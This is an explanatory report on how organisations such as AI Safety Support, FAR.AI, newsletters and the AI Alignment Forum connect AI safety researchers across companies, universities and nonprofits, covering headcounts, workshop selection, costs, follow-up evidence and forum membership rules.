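# How community-building organisations connect AI safety researchers across institutions

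## The researchers and the organisations that connect them

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers try to work out what happens inside trained models, test models for dangerous abilities, and look for training methods that keep a model's behaviour within the bounds its developers intended. Policy researchers study the laws, standards and institutions that might govern the companies building such models. These researchers work in AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes, and some have no employer. Some small organisations exist mainly to connect them, by running events, mailing lists and shared offices or by handling their administration.

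*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) lists writers from more than two dozen institutions, including Stanford, the French computing institute Inria, the think tank Demos, the nonprofit Apollo Research and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, gives his affiliation as "Independent".

### Where the research happens

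Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models. Their safety researchers have access to those models, the computing power to experiment on them, and high pay. Outsiders cannot easily buy these advantages. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a frontier training run in 2025 required more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the calculations), hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers. But access inside the companies is more uneven than outsiders tend to assume, and some employees report having little more than an academic would.

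Company researchers give up control over publication. From around 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned towards commercial products, both tightened the rules on what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts, mostly for how a finding would look, and that the prospect of this review influenced which projects people took on. This is one anonymous account of one company, but the same incentive seems likely to arise wherever researchers need clearance from colleagues who are not researchers.

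University researchers can choose their topics and publish their results without asking a communications team. But the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and only the developers can look inside most of the leading models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the newest systems.

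Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to combine academic freedom with a faster pace. They rely largely on donations because US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding this kind of research. (Transformer has a stake in this subject because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of AI safety work.) Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have public money, and officials listen to them. But they depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, and they must keep some of what they learn from that access confidential.

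Independent AI safety researchers work without an employer or university post, usually on a grant or savings. No one vets their topics or drafts, or provides them with a desk, payroll, computing power or colleagues.

### How many people there are

A headcount from September 2025 estimated the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one.) The compiler searched the web for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and made an educated guess at each one's staff numbers from its website, staff profiles and publications. The compiler listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones.

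The figure counts people employed at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, which is narrower than the number of people doing the research. An academic reader pointed out that many university researchers never use the label, and that the list included few Chinese institutes. The compiler accepted the first point and noted that the count also excludes company staff who work on safety only some of the time. A list of organisations also includes few independent researchers. Some entries are too high. The list credited Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 posts, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. On balance the figure is probably low. Revisions to the estimates of technical researchers have tended upwards, and one reader reckoned that, if the pattern held, the true number was 1.5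 to 2 times as large, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600.

The companies may account for a good part of the shortfall. The 2025 list gave Anthropic 40 technical posts. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* published estimates by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, of 119 safety staff at Anthropic and 373 across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Three of the four companies called the estimates too low but declined to supply their own. However, Glass.ai also used a wider definition of safety staff, which included people working on security or users' mental health and fellows on temporary contracts. This explains part of the gap between 40 and 119.

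*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes a fuller count, for which its writer spent several weeks in spring 2026 trying to find every organisation in the field and establish its headcount and yearly spending. The writer did this work for MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and expected MATS to publish the results later that year.

Publication figures suggest that much of the growth lies outside any such list. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 at the conferences it surveyed, a 38-fold increase that raised their share of accepted papers from 0.5% to 6.4%. The 2025 headcount put growth in technical staff at about 21% a year, or about 2.6-fold over the same five years. The 21% is probably too low, because the compiler assumed that every organisation had its present staff from its first day, but no plausible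 correction would close the gap. A search of 954 safety papers from two machine-learning conferences in 2026 found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150. The search will have missed some links, but most of the authors evidently work elsewhere.

More newcomers are on the way. Around 2,000 people were expected to go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, nearly twice the entire 2025 headcount. The 2,000 figure is an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two training and support organisations, cited in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

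### Why they do not simply find each other

People who share an office get a lot of feedback without asking for it. They run into colleagues at lunch, mention what they are stuck on, and pick the subject up again the next day. Lorenz points out in *Enabling more feedback* that independent researchers and academics in some labs miss this entirely. They can instead send someone a draft, write a blog post or book a video call, but each time they have to ask a favour and supply all the context, and they get one round of comments. Lorenz thinks this keeps people from exploring an idea in depth or getting to know each other well enough to talk freely.

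Lorenz was writing for AI Safety Support, a small organisation that wanted participants for its feedback events, and so had reason to present the problem as serious. But a participant in the first event described a similar problem, saying "I have too little contact with AI safety people." Another said that regular attendance would take too much time. The two replies suggest that the researchers with the most to offer in a conversation often need it least. Lorenz was looking for people with a working knowledge of the field, and said the main difficulty was persuading them to come.

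Finding the right person also takes time for both sides. Alex Altair, who had recently been choosing members for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that he can message someone he knows but has to vet a stranger from scratch. This is sensible for one busy person, but when everyone does it, the field becomes hard for outsiders to enter. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a company researcher who needs clearance to publish a result can hardly discuss it freely with a visitor, who may then spend months on something the company has already tried. So much of the field lives in London or the San Francisco Bay Area that researchers elsewhere meet most of their colleagues online, if at all.

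Academics have long built their careers on papers at peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Many safety researchers outside universities instead put their work on preprint servers, or post it on the discussion site LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier. But researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model) do not engage with academic venues and so keep rediscovering existing methods.

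### What a coordinating body is

A coordinating body mainly connects or supports researchers who work for other organisations or have no employer. A research group exists to produce findings, and any contact it creates among its members is a by-product. A funder supplies money and decides who receives it. A coordinating body may do neither, and it succeeds only when other people's work goes better than it would have otherwise, so its success is hard to see. Field-building is the broader term for work that recruits, trains, connects or supports the people in a field instead of doing the field's research.

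Some organisations fit more than one category. FAR.AI does its own research and also runs workshops for researchers elsewhere. The 2025 headcount listed MATS, Constellation and the London office LISA under technical research, although their main work is training or hosting researchers. Their 48 posts made up about 8% of the "technical researchers" in that count.

Many of the services are ordinary. AISafety.com keeps a map of the field's organisations and programmes, divided into 16 categories according to *Map of AI Safety v2*. It also sends a newsletter on grants about twice a month. *New AI Safety Funding newsletter* explains that it does so because people running projects found it tedious to keep track of funders and their application windows. The site's front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, directs visitors to a chat workspace with thousands of members. Ashgro provides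 fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own.

| Service | What a researcher gets from it | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Time with people from other institutions | FAR.AI's alignment workshops | 80,000 Hours |
| Shared office | A desk among others in the field | Constellation | 80,000 Hours |
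| Fellowship | Training and a professional network | MATS | 80,000 Hours |
| Career advice | Help in finding a role that fits | 80,000 Hours | 80,000 Hours |
| Forum | Quick public discussion of new work | AI Alignment Forum | Transformer |
| Newsletter | Notice of grants and deadlines | AI Safety Funding newsletter | *New AI Safety Funding newsletter* |
| Directory | An overview of who does what | AISafety.com map | *Map of AI Safety v2* |
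| Chat workspace | Answers and introductions | AI Alignment Slack | *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* |
| Fiscal sponsorship | Accounting, grant management and HR | Ashgro | Ashgro |

### The arithmetic of a hub

One argument for a central body is that it reduces the number of links needed to connect organisations. Each of *n* organisations could pair up with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. For 50 organisations that is 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. If all 50 keep in touch with one centre instead, they need only 50 links, and any two organisations are two steps apart. The advantage grows with size, because a fifty-first organisation adds 50 possible pairs but needs only one link to the centre. The 67 technical organisations in the 2025 headcount make 2,211 pairs, and 1,100 people make just over 600,000.

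Most of the 1,225 pairs have no particular reason to talk, so the figure overstates how many links anyone would want to build. A link through a hub is also weaker than a direct one. Two researchers who merely know the same organiser have her word that they should talk, but they haven't learned, as they would by working together, what the other is good at and whether to trust them with an unfinished idea. The formula also leaves out the organiser's time. A newsletter takes about as long to write for 50 groups as for 500, but a good introduction requires somebody to remember what both sides are working on, and requests for introductions can grow with the number of pairs even though the number of links does not.

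If the hub closes, all 1,225 indirect routes are lost at once, whereas a network in which everyone knew everyone would lose only 49 of its 1,225 pairs if one member left. Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes, because people who met through a hub can stay in touch after it closes. How much of the network survives depends on whether members formed lasting direct ties or only got used to asking the hub.

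### AI Safety Support

Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn started AI Safety Support in May 2020 and registered it as an association in Australia that October. Few organisations so small have offered so many of these services. In a funding appeal that year, it said its mission was to help aspiring and early-career researchers "in any way we can", meaning people who wanted to work on the problem but lacked social and institutional support. Both founders had organised events before. Its *Past events* list goes back to August 2019, with workshops and a participant-led "unconference" at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England.

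The longest-running service was the online discussion day. By November 2020 there were two a month, one timed for Europe, Africa and the Americas and the other for Asia, the Pacific, Europe and Africa. A day might open with a talk on unfinished research. *Discussion days* explains that participants then suggested topics and voted on them, and the host assigned people to groups of three to five based on their preferences. Participants could also use separate rooms for one-to-one conversations. The founders thought early ideas were better discussed live, with blog posts and papers to come later.

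In its launch post, AI Safety Support announced a shared calendar of everyone's online events, a list of study guides and research agendas, and an open offer of calls to help newcomers decide what to do next. It also introduced a mentoring scheme with a deliberately low bar for mentors. A third-year PhD student or an independent researcher with a few publications could qualify, because the field was so new that they were already more senior than most people in it. Andrei Alexandru created the AI Alignment Slack, but AI Safety Support helped it grow and used it to continue conversations from the discussion days. One channel was for graduate school applicants, in the hope that students with the same interest might end up in the same programme.

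AI Safety Support also offered coaching, a newsletter and fiscal sponsorship. A reader replying to Hepburn's closing notice, *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, had used its free health coaching, newsletter, fiscal sponsorship and Slack, and found them "super helpful". In 2020 AI Safety Support had needed a sponsor itself, because two donors, one in Canada and one in the US, had promised money only if their gifts were tax-deductible. The founders ended up taking such donations through another charity, Rethink Charity.

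It is harder to tell whether all this produced working relationships. Participants wrote that they had "met several people I need to know" or been exposed to possible collaborators, but one said the value of the people they had met would depend on whether they stayed in touch. The organisers chose which comments to display, and nobody seems to have checked a year later whether working relationships had formed.

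AI Safety Support was cheap to run. EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* records three grants totalling $425,000 by July 2022. The organisation shut in July 2023, but the effect was less abrupt than the loss of a hub might suggest. Its Slack, which needed little beyond some moderation, carried on, and the Australian charity behind AI Safety Support continued to sponsor several other projects. Hepburn moved to Ashgro. The activities that took up someone's working day stopped, and some planned ones did not go ahead. One researcher considering a move to the UK had been counting on AI Safety Support to become a visa sponsor there within a year or two, and commented on the closure notice that the news might now affect the decision.

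## Workshops, conferences and informal meetings

AI Safety Support held its regular discussions online, whereas FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, holds in-person events that last a day or two and chooses who attends. Its main series is the Alignment Workshop. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend.) According to FAR.AI's *Past Events*, the series began in San Francisco in February 2023 with a meeting of 80 machine-learning specialists, which researchers from AI companies and universities helped to organise. FAR.AI has held seven more workshops since. The latest, in July 2026, drew nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). FAR.AI's *Events* calendar lists the next one in San Francisco in April 2027.

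### Choosing the speakers and the guests

Each workshop has a small programme committee. According to *London Alignment Workshop*, the March 2026 committee in London consisted of Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and one member each from Google DeepMind, the University of Illinois and a think tank, The Future Society. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists five members for December 2025, including Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Roger Grosse, who works for both Anthropic and the University of Toronto. The members of such a committee know far more people than one organiser could, including who inside a company has something worth hearing. Four of the five San Diego members also appeared on the programme. This is fairly common at small academic workshops, but it lets a few well-connected people influence what everyone else hears both by planning the programme and by appearing on it.

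*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* records that the workshop's committee came from KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in Shanghai. The speakers included people from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and South Korea's AI safety institute. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* describes talks by 34 people, none from an Asian institution. Distance must explain part of the difference, and perhaps most of it.

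Eight of those 34 speakers came from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Eleven came from universities and academic institutes, six from the UK's AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office, and nine from nonprofits, think tanks and other firms. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. In San Diego, five speakers came from OpenAI, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Speakers made up only about a sixth of the people at the London event and may not have been typical of the rest.

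Everyone else needs an invitation. People who want one fill in FAR.AI's *Events Expression of Interest Form*, giving their position and employer ("Independent" is acceptable), what they hope to learn and what is holding back their research. FAR.AI strongly encourages them to link to their Google Scholar profile, which lists a person's academic papers, and tells them not to expect a reply. It also asks whether it may share their details with partner organisations, so applicants it does not invite might still hear about other opportunities. A list of papers is a quick way to check that a stranger can follow the talks, but it works badly for people who publish on LessWrong or whose employers do not let them publish.

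*My First AI Safety Workshop* (Lim, 2026) gives a newcomer's view of the London event. Lim had worked in physics and in industry before joining the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which accepts fewer than 1% of applicants. Even among the fellows who applied to the workshop, only about 15% got in. Lim knew of about four who did, which implies that about 27 had applied. These are one participant's rough figures, and the rate for applicants outside the fellowship could be quite different.

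Some organisers choose attendees by other criteria. FAR.AI looked for "interest and passion" in people's answers to the registration questions for *FAR.Labs x Ai Salon*, an evening discussion at its Berkeley office. The volunteers behind AISUM25, a one-day meeting in Melbourne, wanted the right mix of perspectives and backgrounds. They acknowledged that many people in their own community might not get a place, and asked them not to take being left out as a judgement on them.

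Invite-only meetings can also bring new people into the field if the organisers recruit outside it. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) advertised an invite-only meeting in London on a chat forum for users of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The institute wanted experts in complexity theory and software verification, including some who had never worked on AI safety. FAR.AI had a similar aim for the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, which it scheduled for September 2026 in Massachusetts with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. It was also invite-only, but academics from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere could apply.

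Organisers can also open part of the programme to people without an invitation. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports that 129 people attended the workshop, about 250 came to an open social afterwards, and nearly 100 joined an informal unconference the next day. The open social let uninvited people meet some of the guests at little extra cost to the organisers.

### Cost, place and date

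Free admission removes only the smaller part of the cost for someone who has to fly. *Announcing ILIAD2* offered free places at a five-day unconference in Berkeley in August 2025, along with need-based help with travel and lodging. AISUM25's organisers volunteered their time and planned to charge about A$50, with a lower price for people who needed it.

The Global Challenges Project's *Our travel support policy* separates decisions about travel funding from decisions about admission. The project, which runs workshops in Berkeley, Boston and Oxford, promises that asking for travel support will not reduce an applicant's chance of a place. It provides food and accommodation, and its travel grants can cover economy flights and most visa fees. But it may offer someone a place and refuse the travel funding, which amounts to a rejection if they cannot pay for the trip themselves.

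Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $166,500 grant for FAR.AI's two-day workshop in New Orleans in December 2023, according to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder. With 100 guests, the grant would come to $1,665 per guest, although the workshop may have had other income.

Holding a workshop alongside a large conference saves many guests the fare, because their employer or university has often already paid for their trip to the conference. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes one held the day before ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Other workshops were not attached to a conference, such as the Santa Cruz meeting described in *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024).

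| Place | Date | Attendance | Neighbouring conference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML | Tan |
| Santa Cruz | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | None | *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR | *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS | *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 | None | *London Alignment Workshop 2026* |
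| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML | *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* |

Holding a safety workshop alongside a machine-learning conference attracts researchers from that field who would not travel overseas for the workshop alone. It favours people who already have a reason to be there, usually a paper to present. The conference organisers also choose the country, and therefore which visa rules apply.

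### Talks and conversations

The Singapore workshop held more than 40 presentations in one day, including 20 five-minute talks, and also offered office hours. Lim found the talks in London, which lasted about ten minutes each, a fast way to pick up the field's vocabulary.

Some speakers tell people in one kind of institution what people in another need from them. In London, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals ignore how companies actually train models. He asked theorists to make testable predictions and to consider how much computing power their proposals would need. In Seoul, Noam Brown of OpenAI explained why a safety test can miss a large improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79%, but the older model had spent longer thinking before it answered. Brown advised testing each model with several different amounts of computing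 power, which is useful advice for a government institute that has to decide whether a model is dangerous.

Lim valued the workshop's conversations more than its talks. The conversations are also harder to replace, since a person at home could learn most of the talks' content from a recording. The organisers encouraged guests to use Swapcard, an app that listed everyone attending and let them book meetings. Lim received invitations before the workshop began and had three or four one-to-one meetings a day, plus many unplanned conversations over coffee and meals.

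Lim was trying to measure whether "unlearning" methods remove dangerous knowledge from a model or only stop it from appearing in the model's answers. Lim asked many people why researchers usually study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, instead of its weights, the numbers set during training. Some had a clear preference. Others asked exactly what Lim was trying to find out, which proved more useful than an answer. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who then went through the project as if reviewing a paper. Over coffee, another researcher showed Lim a paper in progress and suggested getting in touch after the fellowship about collaborating.

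Lim thought the selection had helped, because everyone had "already passed a certain bar" and so started with some trust in each other. This makes sense, since vetting a stranger takes a long time. But Lim was writing in the month of the workshop, when the collaboration was only a suggestion, and fellows who had applied and been rejected might describe the policy less favourably.

Even at a good workshop, most pairs of guests never meet. Among 200 people there are 19,900 possible pairs. If everyone had seven scheduled meetings over two days, roughly as many as Lim had, those meetings would cover 700 pairs, or 3.5% of the total. The choice of those seven people therefore matters a great deal. Two of Lim's best leads came from other guests, who knew more about the field than any app could show.

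### What people may repeat

The London workshop was off the record by default, both in the building and on the event's app. Anyone could agree to let a reporter use a conversation, and speakers in the main hall could choose to go on the record. Journalists could walk around freely, but they had to wear press badges and needed everyone's consent to record or photograph off-the-record sessions. Only registered press and the organisers could write about the event for news outlets. FAR.AI could remove people who broke the rules or restrict their access to future events, which matters in a field with few events of this kind.

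Rules like these let a company researcher voice a doubt about a popular method without seeing it reported in the press. They do not lift the companies' own limits on what staff may disclose. If someone admits in a discussion group that a technique has failed, only the people present find out.

FAR.AI reduces this problem by posting recordings of talks on YouTube. But the recordings leave out the one-to-one meetings, which Lim found most useful and which only invited guests can attend.

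### Whether the contacts last

After most Alignment Workshops, FAR.AI offers the recordings, a newsletter and the form for the next event, but guests largely have to keep up the new contacts themselves. The organisers of one AI safety retreat followed up with participants four months later. Wache reports that 36 people, about 54% of the participants, replied. Of these, 26 had made connections they found useful, and seven had started research collaborations with people from the retreat.

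The seven respondents who started a collaboration were 19% of the 36 who answered the survey, or about 10% of all participants if no one who ignored the survey started one. Some of the seven may have been working with each other, so there may have been fewer than seven projects. Some might also have met without the retreat, since people who attend AI safety retreats tend to move in the same circles. Even so, a tenth of participants is a respectable result for one retreat if the projects produced anything.

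### A narrower subject

In May 2026, alongside the leading computer-security conference IEEE S&P, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, held a workshop on checking claims about AI systems. The organisers wrote in their call for participants, *Verification Workshop*, that much of the relevant work had developed in separate research communities that had had little chance to see how their methods might fit together.

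One problem on the agenda was how an outside auditor can confirm which version of a model a company is running without seeing the model's weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes several methods. A chip can certify what software it is running, but then the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it, avoids this, but producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. The auditor could instead rerun an input and compare the outputs, but models do not always give the same output for the same input. Sensors that measure power use from outside are harder for a company to fool but provide only coarse information. A good system will probably combine several of these methods, and few people know them all.

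*Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* describes an event attended by more than 100 researchers and engineers. The programme included talks, posters, demonstrations and group discussions. Participants followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear without revealing who said it. The organisers had a small travel budget and allowed remote attendance only in exceptional cases.

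The follow-up was much more specific than at the general workshops. The organisers offered quick research grants with a deadline three weeks after the event. They also pointed people to a hackathon in Cambridge, an incubator run by Coefficient Giving, and three organisations that were hiring. This is easier to arrange when everyone is working on related problems. But such a workshop is a poor place to ask whether the whole topic deserves the effort, because nearly everyone present has already decided that it does.

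### Researchers and policymakers

The Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference connects people with different jobs. FAR.AI runs it in Washington with the RAND Corporation and two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for a New American Security. Attendance rose from more than 150 in 2025 to over 200 in March 2026, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). Congressman Bill Foster spoke about a bill on chip security and the cryptographic methods for checking a chip's location. Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford explained that users of an AI service cannot reliably tell which version of a model answered them. Engineers discussed how to prove which version answered at the verification workshop seven weeks later.

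Policymakers can meet experts who can tell them whether a proposed rule would work, and researchers learn what legislators need from them. But a talk that a congressional aide can follow leaves little time for the details other specialists would want to challenge. The organisers' choice of speakers also matters more here than at a technical workshop, because much of the audience cannot easily judge whether an expert is right. The FAR.AI calendar lists a Brussels edition for February 2027, six months after the EU's AI Office gains powers to enforce the AI Act.

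### Open conferences and local meetings

The listing site AI Safety Tracker describes the 2026 Technical AI Safety (TAIS) conference, held in Oxford on 14 May, as a free one-day event for people of all backgrounds, with or without research experience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a company, Noeon Research, organised it. Earlier editions took place in 2024 and 2025. Noeon Research's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* lists an afternoon of talks on subjects from safe autonomous systems to cooperation between China and the West, with posters on display at lunch and during the coffee breaks.

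An open conference can attract people a committee would not have thought to invite. Posters help these people in particular, because presenting a result gives others an easy reason to talk to a researcher they don't know. However, the organisers give up control over who attends, so busy senior researchers can be less sure that a conversation will be worth their time. Attendees also still have to pay for travel and may need to take a day off work for a weekday event such as TAIS, which was held on a Thursday.

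Local meetings cost less and happen more often. Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review* describes a series in Montréal that began in September 2025 and comprised 18 talks and workshops, a hackathon and eight coworking sessions. The talks featured independent researchers and researchers from nearby institutions, and 218 people registered in all. FAR.AI runs a weekly seminar in Berkeley and streams it. Someone who says too little at one local meeting can come back for the next, so these meetings are better suited to forming the gradual acquaintances that independent researchers lack. However, attendees can only meet people who already live in the same city.

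### Evidence from other sciences

None of these accounts can show what would have happened without the event. For that, the best evidence comes from medicine and political science.

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned biomedical researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions for sharing information. The researchers were all interested in the same grant competition. Attending the same session raised a pair's chance of applying for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%. The effect was larger for pairs in the same specialism.

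Most of the 19,900 possible pairs at a 200-person workshop never speak to each other. If the same increase of 0.12 percentage points applied only to the 700 pairs with a scheduled meeting, it would produce fewer than one extra joint application, compared with about 24 if it applied to every pair. The estimate for scheduled meetings is probably too low, because people book meetings with those whose work is close to their own, and such pairs already have a more than 0.16% chance of working together.

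The Harvard researchers worked near one another. AI safety researchers are more scattered, so a meeting may save them more time looking for collaborators, but working together afterwards is also harder, and company staff may need permission. The Harvard researchers also had a grant to apply for, so the verification workshop, with its narrow subject and quick grants, resembles the experiment more closely than the Alignment Workshops do. In either case, a joint application is only an early step towards useful research.

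In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at the last minute. De Leon and McQuillin used the cancellation as a natural experiment in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (2020). They followed more than 15,000 papers due to be presented between 2009 and 2012, either at this meeting or at a similar one in the Midwest that went ahead every year, and compared how downloads of the two groups of papers changed when one meeting was cancelled. Presenting a paper brought it 17 to 26 extra downloads over the next 15 months. In a companion study with Campos, *Lost in the Storm* (2018), they found that the cancellation reduced a participant's chance of co-writing an article with another participant by about 16%.

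The second result is more relevant to AI safety because it concerns new working relationships among people from many institutions. But the cancelled political science meeting was for thousands of participants, and a workshop for 200 selected guests might help each person more or less than a meeting of that size. The download figures probably apply less well to AI safety, because so much of the field's work, including talks, goes straight online. De Leon and McQuillin also found that early-career authors and those at lower-ranked universities gained the most from presenting. Inviting people based on their publication record is likely to exclude many of them.

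## Newsletters, mailing lists, forums and directories

Workshops reach a few hundred people at a time, and only those who are admitted and able to travel. Between events, researchers hear about new results, grants and jobs online. Newsletters send the same information to every subscriber, while forums host public discussions that people can still read years later. Chat workspaces and mailing lists put people in direct contact. Directories and maps let people look things up, such as which funders are taking applications this month.

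Some of these resources need much more upkeep than others. If a newsletter's editor takes a month off, the old issues are unaffected. A forum without moderators fills up with junk. A directory becomes out of date unless someone updates it, because the organisations it lists move, close or change their deadlines.

### Newsletters

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* is a fortnightly digest for readers with no technical background. Its writers, most often Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, pick two or three stories per issue, mainly about AI companies and governments. Issue 86, published on 24 November 2026, covered Anthropic's move to the stock market and lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control.

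In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety said its newsletter had over 23,000 subscribers. That is about 20 times the number of people who worked in AI safety in 2025, so most of the readers must work outside the field. Readers rarely respond to the newsletter, and the twelve issues from mid-June to late November each drew between 16 and 56 likes and at most eight comments. A newsletter like this gives people in different institutions a common set of facts, but it does little to introduce them to each other.

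The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Publications* page describes two companion publications. AI Frontiers publishes essays by outside specialists, and the ML Safety Newsletter summarises technical papers, which probably makes it the most useful of the three to a working researcher. The newsletter is irregular, though, and Reletter's index entry, *ML Safety Newsletter*, shows a gap of a few months between issues 14 and 15. Donors pay for all three, so readers get them free and without advertising.

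Some research groups mainly broadcast their own findings. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reported 10,300 newsletter subscribers in its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. This was 2.8 times the 2024 figure.

Besides its newsletter on grants, AISafety.com sends out a weekly list of events and training programmes. Robertson (2024) announced it in *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs* as a merger of two older newsletters, one for each. Organisers supply the facts, and the editors add a short description of each listing. The number of listings varies a lot. The 5 June 2026 issue of *AI Safety Events & Training* had five events and 12 training programmes, while the issue a week earlier had eight events and no programmes.

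The editors filter by topic but hardly by experience. The 5 June issue advertised a discussion group for readers of a popular book, with two days left to enrol, alongside a three-month fellowship for mathematicians and physicists with a PhD or similar experience. Experienced researchers have to skim many beginners' courses to find something useful, but this may be worth the effort. The following week's issue, for example, included a three-month residency in Beijing for people who wanted to work alongside Chinese researchers, which few people elsewhere would have heard about from a colleague.

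### Forums

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and post about AI safety there. The AI Alignment Forum, run by the same team, is effectively a filtered view of LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, the two sites share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong. Someone has to approve a LessWrong post before it appears on the Alignment Forum.

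Members hold most of the power over what appears on the AI Alignment Forum. According to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), there are about 50 to 100 of them. They can post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment for a living is not enough to become a member, "even if you are doing really great work". The administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members become excited about a person's research.

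A moderator described the usual routes in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*. A person could write good comments on LessWrong and have members promote them, attend an event whose guests receive membership, or do alignment work that the moderator already knew and thought good. The third route favours people who already know the right colleagues. The moderator had also recently reviewed some old applications and approved three or four people.

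Non-members can submit posts and comments to the AI Alignment Forum for review. Each submission appears immediately on LessWrong, where anyone can respond to it. Within three days, a reviewer decides whether it also belongs on the Alignment Forum, and a rejected author gets at least one sentence of explanation. If the reviewers accept a post, its author can join the discussion of it on the forum.

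This procedure followed a dispute. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher complained in 2021 that they had applied three times and had reached the moderators only through a personal contact. The researcher had co-written a review of interpretability research that appeared on the forum, but could not reply to comments on it there. A LessWrong administrator apologised and said the commenting problem was caused by a bug that affected co-authors.

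However, the administrator defended the closed membership. When the team was planning the forum, almost every researcher it consulted said they would not take part in an open one because the quality of most online discussion was so low. Members also act as curators, so the team has to trust their judgement of other people's work. Trial memberships and a submission queue would both take up moderators' time, and people who submitted work to the queue might wait days for a response.

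The applicant replied that a forum anyone can read may still exclude people who want to take part. Anyone can submit a paper to a conference, and the applicant had found it easier to get a safety paper into one than to get a post onto the forum. The applicant said that posting on LessWrong and hoping a member would notice felt passive and risked giving the impression of "an old boys' club". The applicant suggested a separate channel for new posters, but the administrator worried that a fully independent site would lose its critical mass of users, and the team was already short of staff.

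The review queue, which the forum had introduced by August 2021, solves much of this problem. LessWrong publishes each submission immediately, so authors do not have to wait for a response, and they now receive a written explanation instead of the silence the applicant had complained about. The queue did not change the membership rule. A high bar makes sense for the power to promote other people's work, since careless promotion would ruin the filter. It is harder to justify for the right to comment without review, which the forum grants only together with that power.

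How much this matters depends on how many good contributions the filter misses, which nobody seems to have measured. Most people with posts on the forum are not members, according to the administrator, so membership is not the only way to get a post there. But if there are still no more than 100 members, they make up at most a sixth of the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 headcount.

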